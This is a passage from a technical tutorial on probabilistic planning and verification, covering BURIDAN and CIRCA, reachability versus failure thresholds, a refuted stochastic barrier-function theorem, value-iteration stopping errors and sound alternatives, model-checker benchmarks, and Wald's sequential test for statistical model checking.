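Other planners had already used probabilities to judge plans. Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld (1994), in *An Algorithm for Probabilistic Planning*, describe BURIDAN, which looks for a plan whose probability of success reaches a threshold set by the user. In their running example, a robot has to pick up a block. It succeeds with probability 0.95 if its gripper is dry and 0.5 if it is wet, and the gripper starts out dry with probability 0.7. If the robot simply tries to pick up the block, it succeeds with probability

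0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815

The user wants at least a 0.9 chance of success, so BURIDAN adds a step to try drying the gripper first. Drying works with probability 0.8, which raises the chance of a dry gripper to 0.94 and the chance of success to 0.923, and BURIDAN accepts the plan. A reachability check would reject the plan with or without the drying step, because the robot could end up without the block either way. The check would therefore give the planner no reason to add the step.

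Younes and Musliner object partly to the limits of BURIDAN's model. In that model, only the robot's own actions change the world, and each action takes one time step. It can't represent a radar threat that appears by itself and leads to a hit after a random delay.

They also point out that the computation BURIDAN needs for its guaranteed bounds varies a great deal from one problem to another. Kushmerick and colleagues' own experiments support this. They wrote four algorithms for calculating a plan's probability of success and tested them on three families of problems. In each family, a different algorithm's running time grew in proportion to the length of the plan, while the other three algorithms' times grew exponentially. On the problem of picking up a block and painting it, BURIDAN took 4.5 seconds with one algorithm and 405 seconds with another.

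*Plan Development using Local Probabilistic Models* (Atkins, Durfee and Shin, 1996) stayed closer to the original CIRCA and added time-dependent probabilities so that the planner could ignore very unlikely states. For example, an aircraft that flies into a tornado could lose any part of its structure and end up at any height and angle. If CIRCA has to guarantee a response to every such state, it may find no plan that fits its schedule. The new version estimates each state's probability and drops states below a cut-off. If the aircraft enters a dropped state anyway, CIRCA detects this and makes a new plan.

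This saved a lot of computation in a flight simulator. The researchers added a small chance that the extended landing gear would fail at any moment, which doubled the number of states. With a suitable cut-off, the new planner examined at most half as many states as the old one.

The estimates behind the cut-off are rough, however. How likely one state is to follow another depends on when the aircraft's actions take place, but CIRCA schedules them only after it has a plan, so Atkins and colleagues had the planner guess a typical time for each action. Younes and Musliner object that the method gives no bound on the resulting error. Dropping very unlikely states has a similar weakness, because their probabilities can add up. A thousand states with a probability of 0.01% each could together account for 10%. Atkins and colleagues acknowledge that it is virtually impossible to guarantee that dropped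 states don't matter in this way.

Loops cause a more serious error. When a plan returns to a state that the planner has already processed, the method doesn't pass the extra probability on to the states that follow. This can make failure look less likely than it is. Atkins and colleagues note that the error can only make estimates too low, and they present that as a reassurance because the planner never inflates a probability. That reasoning is sensible for the probability of reaching the goal, but not for the probability of failure.

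In the radar example, the aircraft returns to its normal path after each threat, and the next threat can appear there. A calculation that counted only the first pass through this loop would never put the failure probability above 6.2%, but the true probability approaches one as the mission gets longer. Younes and Musliner warn that ignoring loops can lead to serious underestimates, though they add that later work on CIRCA dealt with the problem. Their own method simulates whole runs, including every return to the normal path, up to the time limit.

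## When is a zero-or-nonzero answer the right one?

CIRCA's original check is too strict for many machines. But because it ignores the size of nonzero probabilities, engineers' errors in estimating those sizes can't affect its result, and sometimes this matters more than the lost detail.

### Right answers from wrong numbers

Chatterjee, de Alfaro and colleagues point out in *Qualitative Logics and Equivalences for Probabilistic Systems* that qualitative answers are less sensitive than quantitative ones to errors in a model's probabilities, because in a finite model they depend only on which transitions have nonzero probability.

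The delivery robot's creeping plan passed the 1% threshold on the assumption that each attempt to cross the landing ends on the stairs with probability 0.001. Suppose the real figure is 0.006, with the chance of staying on the landing lower by 0.005. The failure probability is then 0.006/0.506, or about 1.2%, so the plan should not have passed. An error of half a percentage point changes the threshold result but not the reachability result, because the stairs are reachable in both cases.

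A "reachable" verdict isn't very useful even if it survives such errors, because it shows only that the probability of failure isn't zero. An "unreachable" verdict is much more useful because it rules failure out. If a gate across the staircase removes the arrow from the landing to the stairs, the robot cannot fall, however slippery the floor turns out to be.

Designers who require zero probability of failure also don't have to defend a threshold. Chatterjee and colleagues use the example of a randomised scheduler, which picks at random which of a computer's tasks runs next. The natural requirement is that every task makes progress with probability one. Designers who settled for a lower probability would have to work out how much failure the finished system could tolerate, which is rarely easy. The argument is strongest when designers give up little to meet the stricter requirement, as is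 often the case for an algorithm. For a machine outdoors, they may have to give up the whole mission to reach zero, and they would then have to justify that decision instead of a threshold.

Engineers can also run a reachability check before anyone has measured a probability, and the route it finds often exposes a design fault. Suppose the software at a level crossing raises the barriers when a train leaves, without checking the other track. The check finds a route in which a second train arrives before the first one leaves. The engineers should fix this fault even if that rarely happens, although the frequency affects how dangerous the fault is.

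### When someone chooses the outcome

A zero-or-nonzero answer is also the right one when an opponent may be choosing the outcomes that the model attributes to chance. Chatterjee and colleagues analyse each model twice, once with chance deciding what happens and once with an opponent who can pick any outcome with nonzero probability. For safety requirements, the two analyses agree. A planner can avoid failure with probability one exactly when it can avoid failure whatever the opponent picks.

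Suppose a program crashes if a certain 64-bit field in a file holds one particular value. A random file triggers the crash with a probability of about 1 in 18 billion billion, so the program would pass any reasonable threshold for failure probability. The reachability check correctly rejects the program, because an attacker who knows the value can trigger the crash every time.

The two analyses can give different answers about whether a system reaches a goal. In one of the paper's examples, a system stays where it is with probability 1/2 at each step and otherwise moves to its goal. It reaches the goal with probability one, but an opponent who chose the outcomes could keep it from ever getting there.

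Treating chance as an opponent can also give an attacker too much power. Someone who guesses a random 128-bit key succeeds with probability 1/2¹²⁸. Because that is above zero, a reachability check would reject the cipher, and every other cipher with a finite key. The attacker chooses the guess but not the key, and the cipher's security depends on how small the probability of a correct guess is.

### A first pass for numerical methods

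Qualitative checks are useful even to someone who only wants the number. A program that computes failure probabilities can write one equation per state, in which the chance of failing from that state is the weighted average of the chances from its successors. For the robot that always drives, two of the equations are

x_landing = 0.02 + 0.08 · x_landing + 0.9 · x_lift

x_lift = x_lift

Any number satisfies the second equation. Setting x_lift to 0 in the first gives the correct 2.17%, but setting it to 1 gives 100%, so the equations also have a solution in which the robot always falls. A backward search from the stairs never reaches the lift, so the program can set x_lift to 0 before solving the equations.

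Chatterjee and colleagues describe how a program can compute the highest probability of reaching a target by first finding the states that can reach it with probability one. The program then needs to compute probabilities numerically only for the remaining states.

### One missing arrow

A proof that failure has zero probability still holds if the model's nonzero probabilities are inaccurate, but it can be wrong if the model omits a possible outcome. Suppose that in one of every million deliveries, on average, the latch on the gate gives way and the robot falls down the stairs. If the model omits this event, it contains no path to failure, and the check wrongly concludes that the probability is zero. Over 100 deliveries the error hardly matters, because the real risk is about 1 in 10,000. Over a million deliveries, the chance of at least one fall is about 63%.

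A computed probability is also wrong if the model omits an event, but we can bound the error. If the omitted events have a total probability of at most ε per step, the computed failure probability over n steps is off by at most nε, because a real run can depart from the model only after one of those events occurs. With ε at one in a million and 1,000 steps, the true failure probability is at most 0.30% if the computed value is 0.20%, and at most 0.10% if the model "proved" it to be zero. But this correction needs an estimate of ε, so a designer who relies on it can no longer claim to work without probabilities.

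To prove that the probability of failure is zero, engineers therefore need to include every event they cannot rule out. The check will then reject more plans, and under one very common model of noise it will reject all of them.

### Noise without limits

Suppose a drone hovers 10 metres from a wall. Every second, the wind displaces it by a random distance with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and the controller then brings it back. Engineers usually model such disturbances with a Gaussian distribution, which assigns a positive probability to every range of distances. The drone hits the wall if a gust pushes it at least 100 standard deviations towards it, which has a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷⁴ every second. If the drone hovers 10 centimetres from the wall instead, that probability rises to about 16%, but the check returns "reachable" in both cases.

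Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2024) note in *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* that adding Gaussian noise at each step makes the whole state space reachable. The same happens in continuous time with *Brownian motion*, the limit of a random walk whose steps become ever smaller and more frequent. Jafarpour, Liu and Chen (2024) point out in *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* that the reachable set of Brownian motion is the entire space after any positive time. If such noise acts in every direction, a reachability check rejects every plan, even one that keeps the drone still.

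One could reply that no real gust moves a drone 10 metres in a second, and cut the distribution off at, say, 30 centimetres. This works for the hovering drone, because its controller cancels each error before the next one, but it works badly when errors accumulate. Suppose a robot without satellite positioning drifts by up to 30 centimetres per step, again with a standard deviation of about 10 centimetres. After 100 steps it could be 30 metres off course, but only if all 100 errors were as large as possible and in the same direction. The probability that it is within about 3.3 metres of its course is 99.9%. Liu and colleagues object to worst-case analysis for this reason.

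Jafarpour and colleagues compute a *probabilistic reachable set*, a region that contains the state at a given time with probability at least 1 − δ, for every allowed starting state and control input. If δ = 0.001 and the region doesn't overlap the failure states, the chance of being in a failure state at that time is at most 0.1%.

To find such a region, both papers separate the noise from everything else:

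1. Remove the noise and over-approximate the set of states that the system can reach.
2. Find a distance r such that a noisy run stays within r of its noise-free counterpart with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. Enlarge the set from step 1 by r in every direction.

The method is useful only if r is small. In Jafarpour and colleagues' bound, r grows with √log(1/δ), whereas earlier techniques gave √(1/δ). The slower growth matters because the guarantee covers only one moment. A drone with a 99.9% chance of being inside its region at each of 100 times could still have an almost 10% chance of being outside at least once. To bring the total down to 0.1%, an engineer can set δ to 0.00001 for each time. That makes r ten times as large under the earlier scaling, but at most about 30% larger under the new one.

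Under Gaussian noise, no finite r gives δ = 0, so a designer who uses these regions must accept some positive chance of failure.

### A proof of zero that was wrong

A controller might try to keep the chance of failure at zero despite Brownian noise by correcting more strongly as the system nears failure. A common tool for this is a *control barrier function*, which assigns each state a number h that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. In a system without noise, the controller chooses its actions so that h never falls at a rate greater than its current value. Then h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−t), so a system that starts inside the safe region never reaches the edge.

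Clark extended this to systems with Brownian noise in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020; published in *Automatica* in 2021). Clark stated as a theorem that if the controller always keeps μ ≥ −h, where μ is the average rate of change of h, the system stays in the safe region forever with probability one. Clark also used the theorem to derive guarantees for systems that the controller can steer only indirectly and for systems with noisy sensors.

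*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes the theorem with standard Brownian motion on a line. Let the safe region be all positions x ≥ 0, and let h(x) = x. Brownian motion has no drift, so μ = 0, which is at least −h everywhere in the region. The condition holds, so according to the theorem, x should never become negative. But Brownian motion that starts at 0 is negative at any given later time with probability 1/2. If it starts at 1, the probability that it leaves the safe region is about 32% within one time unit, about 92% within 100 units, and 100% given unlimited time.

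Clark's proof divides time at the moments when h crosses a small positive level θ. It then compares h with a simpler process up to each crossing in turn, by induction. This covers all of time only if the crossing times grow without limit, which they don't for Brownian motion. At any instant after Brownian motion reaches θ, however soon, it is below θ with probability 1/2. The chance that it crosses back immediately is therefore at least 1/2, and by a general law about Brownian motion this chance must be either zero or one, so it is one. The same argument applies to every later crossing, so all the numbered crossings happen at the same instant and the induction never gets past it.

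Clark had used the same induction for a second kind of barrier function, which grows to infinity at the edge of the safe region. So and colleagues could neither complete that proof nor find a counterexample, so they proved the result by another method. From it they derived a repaired condition for h:

μ − σ²/h ≥ −h²·α(h)

Here σ is the strength of the noise in h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The new term σ²/h grows very large near the edge, so the controller has to push away from the edge with at least roughly equal strength. Brownian motion without control fails the condition, because with μ = 0 and σ = 1 the left side falls towards minus infinity near the edge.

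Even a push that grows without limit may be too weak. So and colleagues show that what matters is how fast it grows. With σ = 1, the possibilities include:

| Average push away from the edge | Does it grow without limit near the edge? | Can the system reach the edge? |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | yes |
| 1/√h | yes | yes |
| 1/h | yes | no |

*Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) noted that controls that keep the probability of failure at zero need to be unbounded at the edge of the safe region. No motor can supply unlimited force. A digital controller also holds each command fixed until its next update, and Brownian noise can carry the system over the edge in between. A real machine with this kind of noise at the edge of its safe region therefore cannot have zero probability of failure.

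So and colleagues list five later papers that used the false guarantee. One is *Safe Optimal Control Using Stochastic Barrier Functions and Deep Forward-Backward SDEs* (2020), in which Pereira, Exarchos and colleagues trained neural networks to control a simulated pendulum, a pole on a cart and a car. Their safety theorem generalises Clark's, so it is false too, but their simulations are still evidence about the runs they tried. Another, *Generalization of Safe Optimal Control Actions on Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (2021), is about teams of cooperating machines.

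Two of the others are by Matti Vahs and Jana Tumova. One of these, *Non-smooth Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2023), uses a function of the second kind, for which the guarantee can hold, but its proof still relies on the induction over crossings. The fifth is *Safe Collective Control under Noisy Inputs and Competing Constraints* (2023), by Enwerem and Baras. A revised version cites the correction and bases its theorem on the repaired condition, but the optimisation that selects the controls still enforces an inequality of the old form. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) also adopts the repaired condition.

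Other researchers accept a probability of staying safe that is below one. *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) proves that its controller keeps an unstable system with Gaussian noise safe for 50 steps with probability at least 0.98. With an obstacle in the way, the proved lower bound is 0.96, and 6 of 500 simulated runs hit the obstacle. Matsuo, Nishimura and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Safety-critical Control Compensating Safety Probability for Marine Vessel Tracking*, also aim for a probabilistic guarantee, for a ship in wind and waves.

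### When to insist on zero

A designer can reduce the probability of failure to zero only if the disturbances are bounded and the machine can handle the worst of them. CIRCA's robot arm met this condition because it could always respond to an emergency in time. A physical barrier can also reduce the probability to zero, provided that the model includes the ways the barrier can fail.

A zero probability of failure is worth demanding when a machine has to run indefinitely, because even a small steady risk adds up. It is also worth demanding when an attacker can choose the outcome, or when the failure would come from a fault that engineers can easily remove.

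The designer should then check which plans are left. If the only one is to do nothing, the requirement may have moved the harm elsewhere. A drone carrying a defibrillator can avoid every crash by staying on the ground, but the patient may die. If a late delivery also counts as a failure, every plan may have a nonzero probability of failure.

A designer can often require zero probability of failure under a stated condition, then set a limit on the probability that the condition doesn't hold. Suppose engineers prove that a delivery drone cannot cross a playground fence as long as no gust exceeds 15 metres per second. If weather records show that a stronger gust occurs on at most 1 flight in 10,000, the chance of crossing the fence is at most 1 in 10,000 per flight. The proof doesn't depend on how likely the weaker gusts are, so the engineers only have to justify their estimate for the stronger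 ones.

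## How can the failure probability be computed?

A designer who accepts a failure threshold above zero needs to know the failure probability, or at least a bound on it. When the states can be listed and the probabilities are known, this takes only algebra. Take the robot that plugs itself into a charger. Under plan A, an attempt breaks the connector with probability 0.001 and leads to another attempt with probability 0.099, so the failure probability x satisfies

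x = 0.001 + 0.099x

which gives x = 0.001/0.901, or about 0.0011. For plan B, the equation x = 0.8 + 0.1x gives about 0.89. The two plans have the same graph, but their equations differ because the weights appear in them.

*Numerical probabilistic model checking* does the same for chains with many states:

1. Find the states from which the plan cannot fail, by the backward graph search, and set their failure probability to 0.
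2. Set it to 1 for the failure states, and for any state from which failure is certain.
3. For every other state, write one equation, which sets its failure probability to the weighted average of its successors' failure probabilities.
4. Solve the equations together.

In a finite chain, step 1 leaves the equations with exactly one solution. They usually refer to one another. Suppose a robot that misses the charger has to realign itself first, and this breaks the connector with probability 0.002. With a for "attempt" and r for "realign", the equations are

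a = 0.001 + 0.099r

r = 0.002 + 0.998a

Substituting the second into the first gives a ≈ 0.0013.

### Open choices and time limits

In a Markov decision process, a state has one weighted average for each available action. For a worst-case adversary, the state's value is the largest of these averages, and for a planner who wants to avoid failure it is the smallest. On the slippery landing, the planner's equation is

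x = min(0.02 + 0.08x, 0.001 + 0.499x)

The first term is for driving and the second for creeping. The solution is about 0.002, and creeping attains it.

Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, note that a plan that chooses each action based only on the current state can always attain the highest or lowest probability. With 20 states and two actions in each, there are more than a million such plans, but solving the equations finds the best one without trying them all.

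A time limit replaces the equations with a recursion, which Bacci and Parker use for their neural controllers. With no steps left, the failure probability is 1 in a failure state and 0 everywhere else. With k steps left, it is the weighted average of the successors' values with k − 1 steps left. For the robot that always drives:

| Steps left | From the landing | From the mail room |
|---|---|---|
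| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0200 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0216 | 0.0180 |
| 3 | 0.0217 | 0.0212 |

The last entry is the 2.12% found earlier by adding up paths.

Under a time limit, the best action can depend on how many steps remain. Suppose the robot is on the landing and the goal is to maximize its chance of reaching the lift before a deadline. With one step left it should drive, because driving succeeds with probability 0.9 and creeping with 0.5. With two steps left it should still drive, because the chance of success is 0.972 if it drives first and 0.949 if it creeps first. With three or more it should creep, because it has time to try again and creeping rarely ends on the stairs.

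### Delays in continuous time

Many machines change state at irregular intervals. A *continuous-time Markov chain* waits in each state for an exponentially distributed time before it moves. With exponential delays, a pump that runs for 100 hours on average before failing has the same chance of breaking down in the next hour whether it started a minute ago or a month ago, so the state doesn't need to record how long the pump has been running.

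Suppose two such pumps keep a cellar dry, and repair times are also exponential, with an average of one hour. The cellar floods if one pump breaks down while the other is being repaired. A program can find the chance of a flood within 100 hours by using *uniformisation*, which turns the continuous-time chain into one that moves in steps.

The chain leaves the state "both running" at a rate of 0.02 per hour and "one running" at 1.01 per hour. Both states can be modeled with one clock that ticks at random times, on average 1.01 times per hour, the faster of these rates. If both pumps are running, a pump breaks down at each tick with probability 0.02/1.01, or about 2%, and otherwise nothing changes. If one is running, at each tick either the repair finishes, with probability 0.99, or the cellar floods, with probability 0.01.

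The clock now ticks at the same rate in every state, so the number of ticks in 100 hours doesn't depend on what the pumps do. It follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 101. The chance of a flood is therefore

Σₙ (probability of n ticks) × (probability of a flood within n steps)

The second factor comes from the recursion for time limits. The sum has infinitely many terms, but the program can stop adding them at 160 ticks, because the chance of more than 160 ticks is below one in a million. The result is about 1.9%.

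### Putting the question to a program

Engineers write such questions in a formal logic. For models that move in steps, a common one is PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic), which Hansson and Jonsson proposed for Markov chains and other researchers extended to Markov decision processes. The query

P≤0.01 [ F≤3 stairs ]

asks whether the robot reaches the stairs within three steps with probability at most 0.01. The letter F stands for "finally". For the driving robot the answer is no.

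CSL (continuous stochastic logic) extended PCTL to continuous time in the late 1990s. In CSL, the query

P≤0.02 [ F≤100 flood ]

asks whether the chance of a flood within 100 hours is at most 2%, and for the two pumps the answer is yes. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, early work on PCTL aimed at the performance and reliability of systems such as computer networks. CSL and its extensions can also express long-run requirements, for example that a network is available at least 98% of the time.

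Engineers can also compute the failure probability itself. In PRISM, a widely used model checker, the query Pmax=? [ F "stairs" ] returns the highest probability of ever reaching the stairs. Storm accepts the same notation. A third general-purpose package, the Modest Toolset, includes the model checker mcsta and the simulator modes. *UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns et al., 2026) presents a file format that PRISM, Storm and mcsta can all read and write, so an engineer can build a model with one program and solve it with another.

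### The trap in value iteration

Solving millions of equations by substitution is slow, so the programs usually approximate. Kwiatkowska and colleagues name *value iteration* as the most common method in their 2021 paper. It starts with 1 for the failure states and 0 for all others, then repeatedly recalculates every state's weighted average from the current values. This is the same recursion as for time limits, but without a fixed last step. After k rounds, the values are the probabilities of failing within k steps, and they rise towards the probability of ever failing as k grows.

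With a time limit of k steps, the program stops after k rounds, and its answer is exact apart from rounding error. Without a time limit, it needs a test for when the values are close enough. For years, programs stopped when no value changed by more than a small amount in one round.

Suppose a space probe is listening for a signal. Each hour, it has a 0.00005 probability of detecting the signal and finishing its mission, and the same probability of suffering a fatal fault. Otherwise it keeps listening. The two endings are equally likely, so the failure probability is 0.5. Value iteration starts with an estimate of 0 and raises it to 0.00005 in the first round. If the program is set to stop when the estimate changes by less than 0.0001, it returns 0.00005, which is too low by a factor of 10,000.

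The remaining error in this example is always about 10,000 times the latest change. Stopping when the change falls below one millionth therefore gives 0.49, after about 39,000 rounds. Measuring the change as a fraction of the current value helps, but not enough. If the iteration stops when that fraction falls below 0.0001, the result is about 0.25.

These errors make a plan look safer than it is, because value iteration approaches the failure probability from below. A program that stops too early can accept a plan it should reject.

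Quatmann and Katoen showed that this happened in real programs. On a small Markov decision process whose correct answer is 0.75, PRISM and Storm both returned 0.7248 with the precision set to 10⁻⁶. With the precision at 10⁻⁸, they returned 0.7497. A user who didn't already know the answer could not have told how far off either result was.

### Closing in from both sides

*Interval iteration* runs a second calculation, which starts at 1 for every state that isn't known to be safe. These values fall towards the failure probability while the first set rises, so the true answer always lies between them. For the probe, the bounds after one round are 0.00005 and 0.99995, so the calculation is clearly unfinished. The program stops when the gap is small enough. Getting within 0.0001 of the answer takes about 85,000 rounds.

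Two research groups discovered this stopping rule independently about a decade ago, as Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), who include members of one of the groups, recount in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*. Both also had to deal with upper bounds that never fall. The delivery robot can wait in the mail room, so the equation for its highest failure probability there is

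x_mail = max(x_mail, 0.1 · x_mail + 0.9 · x_landing)

The true maximum is 2.17%, but an upper bound that starts at 1 stays at 1 because the first term copies it. The remedy is to merge each *end component*, a group of states in which a plan can stay forever, into a single state that keeps only the actions leading out. In the mail room, this removes the option of waiting.

Interval iteration can be slow. On Quatmann and Katoen's small example it took about 300,000 rounds. Their own method, *sound value iteration*, gets its bounds from the runs that have already ended. Let f be the probability that a run fails within k steps, and u the probability that it is still undecided after k steps. For any starting state, f/(1 − u) is then the share of decided runs that failed. The program calculates this share for every undecided state and takes the smallest and the largest. The true failure probability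 lies between

f + u × (smallest share) and f + u × (largest share)

For the probe after one step, f is 0.00005, u is 0.9999, and the share is 0.00005/0.0001 = 0.5. Only one state is undecided, so both bounds equal 0.5 after a single round. Most models have many undecided states with different shares, so the gap closes more gradually. In Quatmann and Katoen's experiments, the method gave an average speed-up of about 20%.

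*Optimistic value iteration* runs the ordinary method from below, adds a little to each value, and tests whether the raised values are a valid upper bound by recalculating every state once from them. If no value goes up, the raised values are at or above the true ones. For the probe, only guesses of at least 0.5 pass this test. A guess of 0.00015 would rise to about 0.0002, so the program would reject it and continue.

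### Which method should one use?

Two older alternatives are *policy iteration* and *linear programming*. Policy iteration picks a plan, solves its equations, switches to any action that looks better, and repeats until nothing changes. Linear programming turns each equation into inequalities, one per action, and solves them with a general optimisation program. Of these methods, only linear programming is guaranteed to run in time polynomial in the size of the model. The others can take exponentially long in the worst case.

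Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, in *The Revised Practitioner’s Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, compared all of them on 80 problems with a limit of 15 minutes each. The journal version appeared in March 2026. The preprint's results include:

| Method | Solved, no error found | Wrong | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value iteration, Storm | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| Ordinary value iteration, mcsta | 72 | 7 | 1 |
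| Interval iteration, Storm | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Optimistic value iteration, Storm | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Linear programming with Gurobi, Storm | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| Linear programming with exact fractions, Storm | 10 | 0 | 70 |

Reference values were available for 71 of the problems, and a result counted as wrong if it differed from the reference by more than 0.1%. Ordinary value iteration was fastest but got several answers wrong. Linear programming was much slower, despite its better theoretical guarantee.

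A sound method can still give wrong answers if its implementation has a bug. In mcsta, interval iteration returned 12 wrong results and sound value iteration returned 13. Hartmanns and colleagues suspect errors in the code that merges end components. They found that no sound method was clearly best, and that on some problems the choice of program mattered about as much as the choice of method.

They also built a family of models that is hard for every method. At length 20, the model has only 41 states: a start with a chain of 20 states on each side. One end of the line is the target. At each state, a player can try to move one place outwards, which sends them back to the start half the time, or jump to one of the two ends at random. Persisting with moves can improve the player's chances, but reaching an end that way takes about a million tries, and the advantage is so small at first that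 a program can round it away. The highest probability of reaching the target is 2/3, but ordinary value iteration returned 0.5. On longer chains, policy iteration and every linear programming solver that used rounded numbers failed too. The sound versions of value iteration gave correct answers but became extremely slow. Storm's exact arithmetic also got the right answer but took longer.

The guide recommends ordinary or optimistic value iteration as the default for most models. A safety check should use optimistic value iteration or another sound method, since a 5-in-80 chance of an undetected error is hard to justify when Storm's sound methods solved more of the problems.

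### Too many states

All these methods normally store every state, and the number grows very fast. Ten robots with four states each have about a million joint states, and twenty have about a trillion. Brázdil and colleagues put the practical limit of value iteration at a few million states, beyond which programs run out of time or memory. Linear programming often performs worse than the other methods beyond a few thousand states.

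A *decision diagram* compresses a regular model by storing repeated patterns in the transition table only once. Volk and colleagues fit the orchard game's nearly 45,000 transitions into a diagram with 946 nodes. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report in their 2025 survey that researchers used such diagrams to analyse models of the Bluetooth protocol with more than 10 billion states. A program can also compress a model by merging states that behave identically, which removes 95% of the orchard game's states. But merging took more time than it saved on almost all of the 80 problems in the practitioner's guide.

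Another approach avoids building most of the model. In the method of Brázdil and colleagues, every state begins with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1 on its failure probability. The program simulates a run, builds the states it meets, and updates the bounds, which can then steer the next run towards states that still matter to the result. The program stops when the bounds at the starting state are close enough, even if it has never visited most other states.

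Suppose a warehouse robot has a million possible states, but its plan keeps it within 2,000 of them with probability 99.95%. If the robot fails within those 2,000 states with probability 0.2%, the total failure probability is between 0.2% and 0.25%. The plan therefore passes a 1% threshold even though 998,000 states are unexplored. The upper bound is calculated by counting every unexplored state as a failure, so it is guaranteed to hold, a guarantee CIRCA lacked when it dropped unlikely states.

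The random runs determine only which parts of the model the program explores, so an unlucky sample can slow the calculation but cannot make the bounds wrong. The method saves little when a plan visits all parts of the model about equally often. Hartmanns and colleagues note that partial exploration can make a calculation faster or slower, depending on the model's structure.

*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork et al., 2024) describes 19 programs that took part in a 2023 comparison. They include PET, which specialises in partial exploration, and STAMINA, which builds ever larger parts of continuous-time chains that may have infinitely many states. The organisers had compared tools on basic reachability problems in 2019 and 2020. By 2023 they considered support for these mature and turned to harder problems, such as those where only part of the state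 can be observed. These programs also can't directly analyse a neural policy that reacts to continuous measurements, because nobody can list its states.

### The delays in CIRCA's model

The radar example has only a few states, but its delays aren't exponential. The time until the next event depends on how long each event has been pending, so uniformisation doesn't apply.

One could keep the intervals, drop the distributions and let an adversary choose each delay. PRISM and the Modest Toolset can analyse such models with clocks, called probabilistic timed automata. But an adversary would always choose the slowest evasion and the earliest hit, so the highest failure probability would be 1, while the real probability within 200 units is 2.4%. This result would be no more informative than CIRCA's old check.

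Another option is to approximate each delay with a series of exponential stages. For the delay of 25 to 50 units before evasion, 27 equal stages reproduce both the mean and the standard deviation. The fixed delay of 120 units before a possible hit is much harder to approximate, because even 14,400 stages would leave a standard deviation of one unit. Any such series can also finish almost immediately, so the approximation gives a positive failure probability even for missions shorter than 120 units, where the true value is zero.

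A third approach divides each delay's range into short intervals, keeps the probability of each interval, and lets the adversary choose the exact delay only within an interval. This gives a true upper bound on the failure probability, which tightens as the intervals shrink. The program has to store how long every pending event has waited, and each additional event multiplies the number of states. That may be manageable for one aircraft and one threat, but not for a dozen of each. The Modest Toolset's simulator, modes, avoids this growth by generating one run at a time, and it accepts general delay distributions directly.

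## How can simulation decide whether a plan is safe enough?

To simulate the radar example, a program needs to store only the current state and the time left until each pending event. It draws a random delay for each pending event and jumps to the earliest one. It then subtracts the elapsed time from the other delays and draws new delays for events that have just become possible. The run ends when a hit destroys the aircraft or the time limit passes. The delays can have any distribution the program can sample from.

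The share of simulated runs that end in failure estimates the failure probability, but chance can make it too high or too low. *Statistical model checking* uses simulated runs to decide whether a claim about a probability holds, while keeping the chance of a wrong decision below a limit set in advance. Younes and Musliner based their version on *acceptance sampling* from factory quality control, where inspectors test a few items and then accept or reject the whole batch.

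### Two hypotheses with a gap between them

Suppose the failure threshold is 5%. No practical number of runs can reliably tell a plan with a failure probability of 4.99% from one with 5.01%. Younes and Musliner therefore leave a gap around the threshold, the *indifference region*. If it extends one percentage point either way, the test compares two hypotheses:

- The failure probability is at most 4%.
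- The failure probability is at least 6%.

The designer also chooses two error rates. The first, α, limits the chance of rejecting a plan whose failure probability is at most 4%. The second, β, limits the chance of accepting one whose failure probability is at least 6%. Between 4% and 6%, either answer is acceptable to the designer. A designer who cannot tolerate a failure probability above 5% therefore needs to put the top of the region at 5%, for example by comparing 3% with 5%.

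The simplest test fixes the number of runs beforehand and accepts the plan if few enough of them fail. *Statistical Model Checking* (2010), an overview of the field, calls this a single sampling plan. With both error rates at 5%, the test would take roughly 1,300 runs here, even for a plan that fails half the time and already looks unsafe after twenty runs.

In 1945, the statistician Abraham Wald published a sequential test, which checks the evidence after every run and stops once the evidence is strong enough. The tutorial *Simulation + Hypothesis Testing for Solving the Probabilistic Model Checking Problem* (Legay and Viswanathan, 2009) notes that the test's average number of runs is the lowest possible when the true probability is exactly at either edge of the indifference region. Wald's test is still the traditional choice in statistical model checkers, according to *Statistical Verification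 of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026).

### Wald's test as a running score

Wald's test compares how well the two hypotheses predict the results. A failed run is 0.06/0.04 = 1.5 times as likely if the failure probability is 6% as it is if the probability is 4%. A safe run is 0.94/0.96, or about 0.979, times as likely. Multiplying these factors over all the runs would give the overall comparison, but it is easier to add their logarithms. The score starts at zero, and then

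- each failure adds ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405
- each safe run subtracts about 0.0211.

The test rejects the plan when the score reaches ln((1 − β)/α) and accepts it when the score falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). With both error rates at 5%, these limits are +2.94 and −2.94, so the test reaches a decision when the results are at least 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other.

We can also state the rule in terms of the number of failures f in n runs:

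accept if f ≤ 0.0494n − 6.90

reject if f ≥ 0.0494n + 6.90

On a graph of failures against runs, these are two parallel lines, and the test continues while the count of failures stays between them.

Younes and Musliner ran this test on the aircraft plan with a time limit of 200 units. The score crossed the acceptance line after 201 runs, 3 of which failed. It was then 3 × 0.405 − 198 × 0.0211, or about −2.95. A plan that never failed would pass after 140 runs, and each failure delays acceptance by about 20 runs. The test would reject a plan that failed every time after 8 runs.

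Three failures in 201 runs is 1.5%, well below the true failure probability of about 2.4%. The gap doesn't affect the decision, because both numbers are below 4%, but nobody should quote 1.5% as the plan's failure probability.

### Plans near the threshold take longest

Wald also derived an approximate formula for the average number of runs. For the settings above, it gives:

| True failure probability | Average number of runs |
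|---|---|
| 0 | 140 |
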